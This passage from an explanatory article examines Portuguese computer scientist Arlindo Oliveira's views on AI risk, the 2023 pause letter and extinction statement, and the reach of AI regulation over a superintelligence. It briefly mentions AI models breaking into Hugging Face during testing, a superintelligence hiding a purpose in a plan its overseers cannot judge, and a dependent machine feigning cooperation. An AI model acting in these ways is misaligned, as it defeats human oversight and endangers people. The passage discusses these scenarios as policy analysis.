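Oliveira might not regard every replacement of people by machines as a catastrophe, so even an estimate of the probability of replacement would not settle how much danger he sees. In the essay that led to the Expresso interview, he predicted that AIs will be humanity's partners in building the society of the future and also, "in a certain way, our descendants", as Azevedo quotes him. He said in the interview that he had wanted to explain why intelligence appeared, what it is now, and how artificial intelligence can replace it.

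Parents usually hope that their children will outlive them. If intelligent machines are humanity's children, a future with machines and no people could be a succession, and perhaps even a good outcome. Under the usual definition of existential catastrophe, any future without people counts as extinction, but whether humanity's prospects would also be lost depends on whether "humanity" can include machines.

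An interview published by Jornal de Negócios in April 2018 suggests that Oliveira views digital minds favourably. Instituto Superior Técnico's list translates its title as "Digital Minds are a sort of insurance for the human race". The entry says digital minds could be the future of the human race, whose descendants might travel between the stars. Because insurance compensates for a loss, the comparison suggests that the end of biological humanity would still be a misfortune, but a smaller one if digital minds remained.

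"In a certain way" is a cautious phrase, and people and machines can be partners only if both exist at the same time. Oliveira also plainly treats the case of a machine that stops global warming by killing everyone as a failure, which rules out the most extreme reading. He leaves open the gentler case, in which people dwindle over many generations, or copy their minds into computers, while machines gradually take over. To judge that case, he would have to decide what machines must inherit from people to count as their heirs. A machine might continue human science without sharing any human values or having any experiences.

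## What has he said about pausing or regulating AI?

Oliveira supports regulating AI, mainly its riskier uses. In January 2026 he wrote that slowing innovation is not the way to make people flourish. He is not known to have commented on the two best-known appeals of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter". The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (quoted in Nakagawa, 2023). El Mundo's *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (2023) reported that the laboratories were meant to agree on safety protocols during the pause, and that almost 3,000 people had signed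 within days. Signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Martínez (2023), in *Could We Stop Breaking Things With AI?*, attributed the proposal to the speed at which tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney had appeared.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues quote its single sentence in an essay for the magazine Noema: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed it, according to Graphic News' *Especialistas de inteligência artificial adverte do risco de extinção* (2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

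The letter specified who should stop, what they should stop doing and for how long. The statement only ranked a danger. It set no deadline and did not ask anyone to stop, so the heads of three leading laboratories could sign it and go on training larger models. Someone could also accept either document and reject the other. For example, a person worried about disinformation might want a pause but find talk of extinction absurd, and a person who takes extinction seriously might expect a six-month pause to change nothing.

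Oliveira spoke about AI in public several times that spring. Instituto Superior Técnico's list of interviews includes a podcast about the dangers of AI on 12 April, an interview about the difficulties of regulating AI applications on 28 May, and a radio programme about AI's impacts on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Arlindo Oliveira at the "Sociedade Civil" TV program* (2023) records that he also took part in a television discussion of regulation on 12 April. None of these entries mentions the letter or the statement, but they are only a line or so long, so he may well have discussed both.

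A 2023 book chapter he wrote with Mário Figueiredo touches on the subject. Cansado (2024), in *Inteligência Artificial no setor da saúde*, cites it for the point that people have called for controls and even limits on AI's development. That citation doesn't show whether Oliveira himself supports or opposes limits.

A missing signature on the pause letter would be weak evidence of anyone's view. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned about AI for two decades, did not sign it because he thought it understated the danger. He wanted to shut everything down. Support for regulation is also weak evidence. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver questioned the pause in *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (El País, 2023), where she also called for intelligent regulation and an end to abusive practices by AI companies.

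### The January 2026 essay

Oliveira came closest to discussing a pause in a short essay for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Oliveira (2026) wrote that flourishing alongside AI "will not be achieved by slowing innovation". What it takes, in his view, is "aligning" new technology with what people value and are able to do. He called this a cultural, educational and civic challenge more than a technical one.

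He named three means. The first is to teach people to think. Because answers are now abundant but judgment is scarce, schools should spend less time on facts and more on reasoning, and train people to question what an AI tells them. The second is reliable information, which requires good journalism, transparent data sources, fact-checking and institutions that reward accuracy over engagement. The third is a realistic public understanding of AI, free of both hype and "reflexive fear", so that users know when to rely on a system, when to override it and when to leave it alone.

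Oliveira uses "aligning" broadly because the center had asked how individuals and societies could stay resilient as AI changes their lives. Most of his proposals would change people and institutions rather than the AI systems that technical alignment aims to change. This difference matters for AI agents, because a user's good judgment can't prevent an action the agent has already taken.

Oliveira's sentence about slowing innovation can fairly be read as a preference against slowing down, though he was answering a question about something else. He treated slowing and aligning as alternatives, and he assumed that AI systems "will continue to grow in power". Read literally, however, the sentence does not rule out a pause. A supporter of the 2023 letter could agree that slowing down does not make anyone flourish and still want six months to write safety protocols.

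In the essay, Oliveira did not address the main argument for slowing AI development because of superintelligence, which is that researchers may need more time to learn how to control it. If they would find a reliable method of control before a machine able to escape human control arrived, there would be no need to slow down. If they would find it later, a six-month pause would help only if the gap were six months or less. For example, if the machine would arrive in 5 years and the method would take 5.3 years, the pause would be enough. If the method would take 9 years, the pause would be far too short, but halving the speed of AI progress throughout would work, because the machine would then arrive in 10 years.

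This illustration assumes that safety research keeps its pace while everything else slows. That is doubtful, because researchers need powerful models to test their methods on. If S doubles along with T, slowing down gains nothing. Whether slowing would help therefore depends on how much safety research can be done in advance. Someone who thinks very little can be done in advance has a good reason to prefer alignment work to a pause. Oliveira may hold that view, but he did not give it as his reason.

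### The regulation he supports

Oliveira has been clearer about regulation. According to an undated summary by Instituto Superior Técnico, he discussed the European Union's plans on the radio programme Fórum TSF and argued that rules are necessary to control high-risk uses of AI, such as medical or legal ones. He wanted to balance protecting users' rights with keeping companies competitive. He also predicted that separate rules for particular sectors would emerge in time.

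The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers approved in 2024, illustrates what rules for high-risk uses involve. Cansado, writing about medicine, singles out two requirements, that a system's results be explainable and that people oversee its work. She reports that some scholars would put accuracy first and accept a system that nobody can explain. She responds that explanations help people find errors and bias that threaten patients. Oliveira made a similar point about hiring systems in 2019.

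In March 2024 he told Mais Educativa that AI rules should protect human rights without preventing the technology's development, because its potential benefits are so large. He called this balance "crucial" (translated) but not especially easy to reach. He listed ranking applicants for jobs or university places, self-driving vehicles, weapons and marketing as sources of benefit.

The list is surprising. Ranking job applicants was his own main example of how a system can learn to discriminate. The AI Act treats AI in recruitment and university admissions as high-risk, and does not apply to purely military systems. So lawmakers have to strike his balance within each use, rather than by leaving beneficial uses alone and controlling dangerous ones. For instance, they could let a company rank applicants with AI if it checks the results for discrimination.

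By September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction, Oliveira was calling for a commitment to regulating the use of AI systems, according to a paraphrase by the broadcaster RTP. The interview was about AI agents and human control, so this is the call for regulation in which he comes closest to the control problem. The word "use" is RTP's, so it doesn't show that he wants no rules on how companies develop AI.

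### Would these rules reach a superintelligence?

Most of the rules he has named take effect when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, but a superintelligence could become dangerous before then. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested and had not been put to use in medicine or law. A general system is also hard to regulate sector by sector, because each regulator would see only its behaviour in one field.

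Human oversight is the closest thing to a safeguard against loss of control, but it works only while the overseer can judge what the machine is doing. A doctor can check an AI's diagnosis against the scan and the patient, but if a superintelligence designed a new power grid, its overseers might not be able to tell a good plan from one with a hidden purpose.

Other measures, including the pause letter and part of the AI Act, depend on how powerful a system is rather than on what people use it for. The Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and it presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

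| Measure | When it takes effect | Reach over a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses | When someone uses AI for diagnosis, say | Only in those uses, and only while people can judge its work |
| Sector-specific law | When someone uses AI in that sector | The same, one sector at a time |
| Rules on the use of agents | When an agent starts work for a user | Could limit its access to other systems, but would miss training and testing |
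| The AI Act's duties for the largest models | When training passes a set amount of computing | Covers development, but depends on developers finding the danger |
| The 2023 pause | Before training starts | Prevents new systems, for as long as every laboratory complies |

A government that weighs safety against the success of its own companies has a reason to relax its rules whenever a rival does. The pause letter addressed every laboratory at once so that none would fall behind by stopping. Oliveira's balance between rights and competitiveness has no similar safeguard unless governments agree on common rules.

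Richards and colleagues would not see the focus on present uses as a defect. They think extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely, and that because governments can pass only so many laws, work on a hypothetical machine takes time away from surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. Measures against a rogue AI can also conflict with measures against present harms. Restricting the public release of AI models makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. In effect, they argue that c in the inequality p > c/(e × L), which gave the probability of AGI above which preparing is worthwhile, is larger than it looks because it includes the present harms that regulators would neglect.

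They add that people would have warning, because an AI would need humans until machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and transport it depends on. Each step towards that point would be a chance to intervene. They also note that robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but a weaker reason to wait. A chance to intervene is useful only if someone has the authority to act, which usually requires a law passed beforehand. The warning signs may also be weak because, according to Bostrom, a machine that still needed people would have every reason to cooperate with them. Richards and colleagues do accept a rule keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. That rule would serve both purposes, since it governs how AI is used and would also limit what a superintelligence could do.

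Oliveira's proposals on regulation fit their priorities well, but his 2019 argument that even a remote chance of AGI deserves very special attention does not. He has not said what law, if any, should follow from that argument.

### Moniz Pereira's criticism

In June 2023 Luís Moniz Pereira, who had warned about an AI race four years earlier and had signed the pause letter, said that Oliveira plays down the harms of AI and that Oliveira's articles did not disclose his seat on the board of Caixa Geral de Depósitos, Portugal's state-owned bank. No reply from Oliveira has been found.

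Oliveira's curriculum vitae from Caixa Geral de Depósitos confirms that he is a non-executive director of the bank, and Caixa Geral de Depósitos (2024) listed him as "Administrador" (director) in the programme for an event where he spoke about the future of AI. Neither document gives the date of his appointment, so they do not show whether he held the seat in June 2023. They do show that he sat on the bank's digital advisory board in 2019 and 2020.

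Disclosure would matter most in an article about regulation. Banks use AI to assess loan applicants' creditworthiness, which the AI Act classes as high-risk, so a bank has a stake in how strict such rules are but no obvious stake in whether superintelligence is possible. It would be fair to criticize him for not disclosing an interest, but that would not make his arguments wrong.

His other business ties do not seem to have kept him from discussing catastrophe. The same curriculum vitae lists him on the innovation advisory board of the law firm Vieira de Almeida (VdA). In an interview with VdA, he imagined a machine killing the human race to stop global warming.

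As for the criticism that he played down harms, he was naming them well before 2023. Instituto Superior Técnico lists a 2017 interview titled "The technological revolutions may destroy 50% of the jobs". In 2019 he told Azevedo he was convinced that privacy would become scarcer. He also named risks, including disinformation, in the 2024 interview, but that was after the criticism, so it isn't evidence against it.

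Someone can also mention a harm and still give it too little weight. In 2024 Oliveira expected automation to take over repetitive work such as summaries and minutes, but thought creative professions would survive. The greatest danger he saw was that training would not keep up with the demand for new skills, which is a mild worry compared with the loss of half of all jobs. Moniz Pereira's criticism is stronger on loss of control, because nine months after it Oliveira still described human control over AI as "total".
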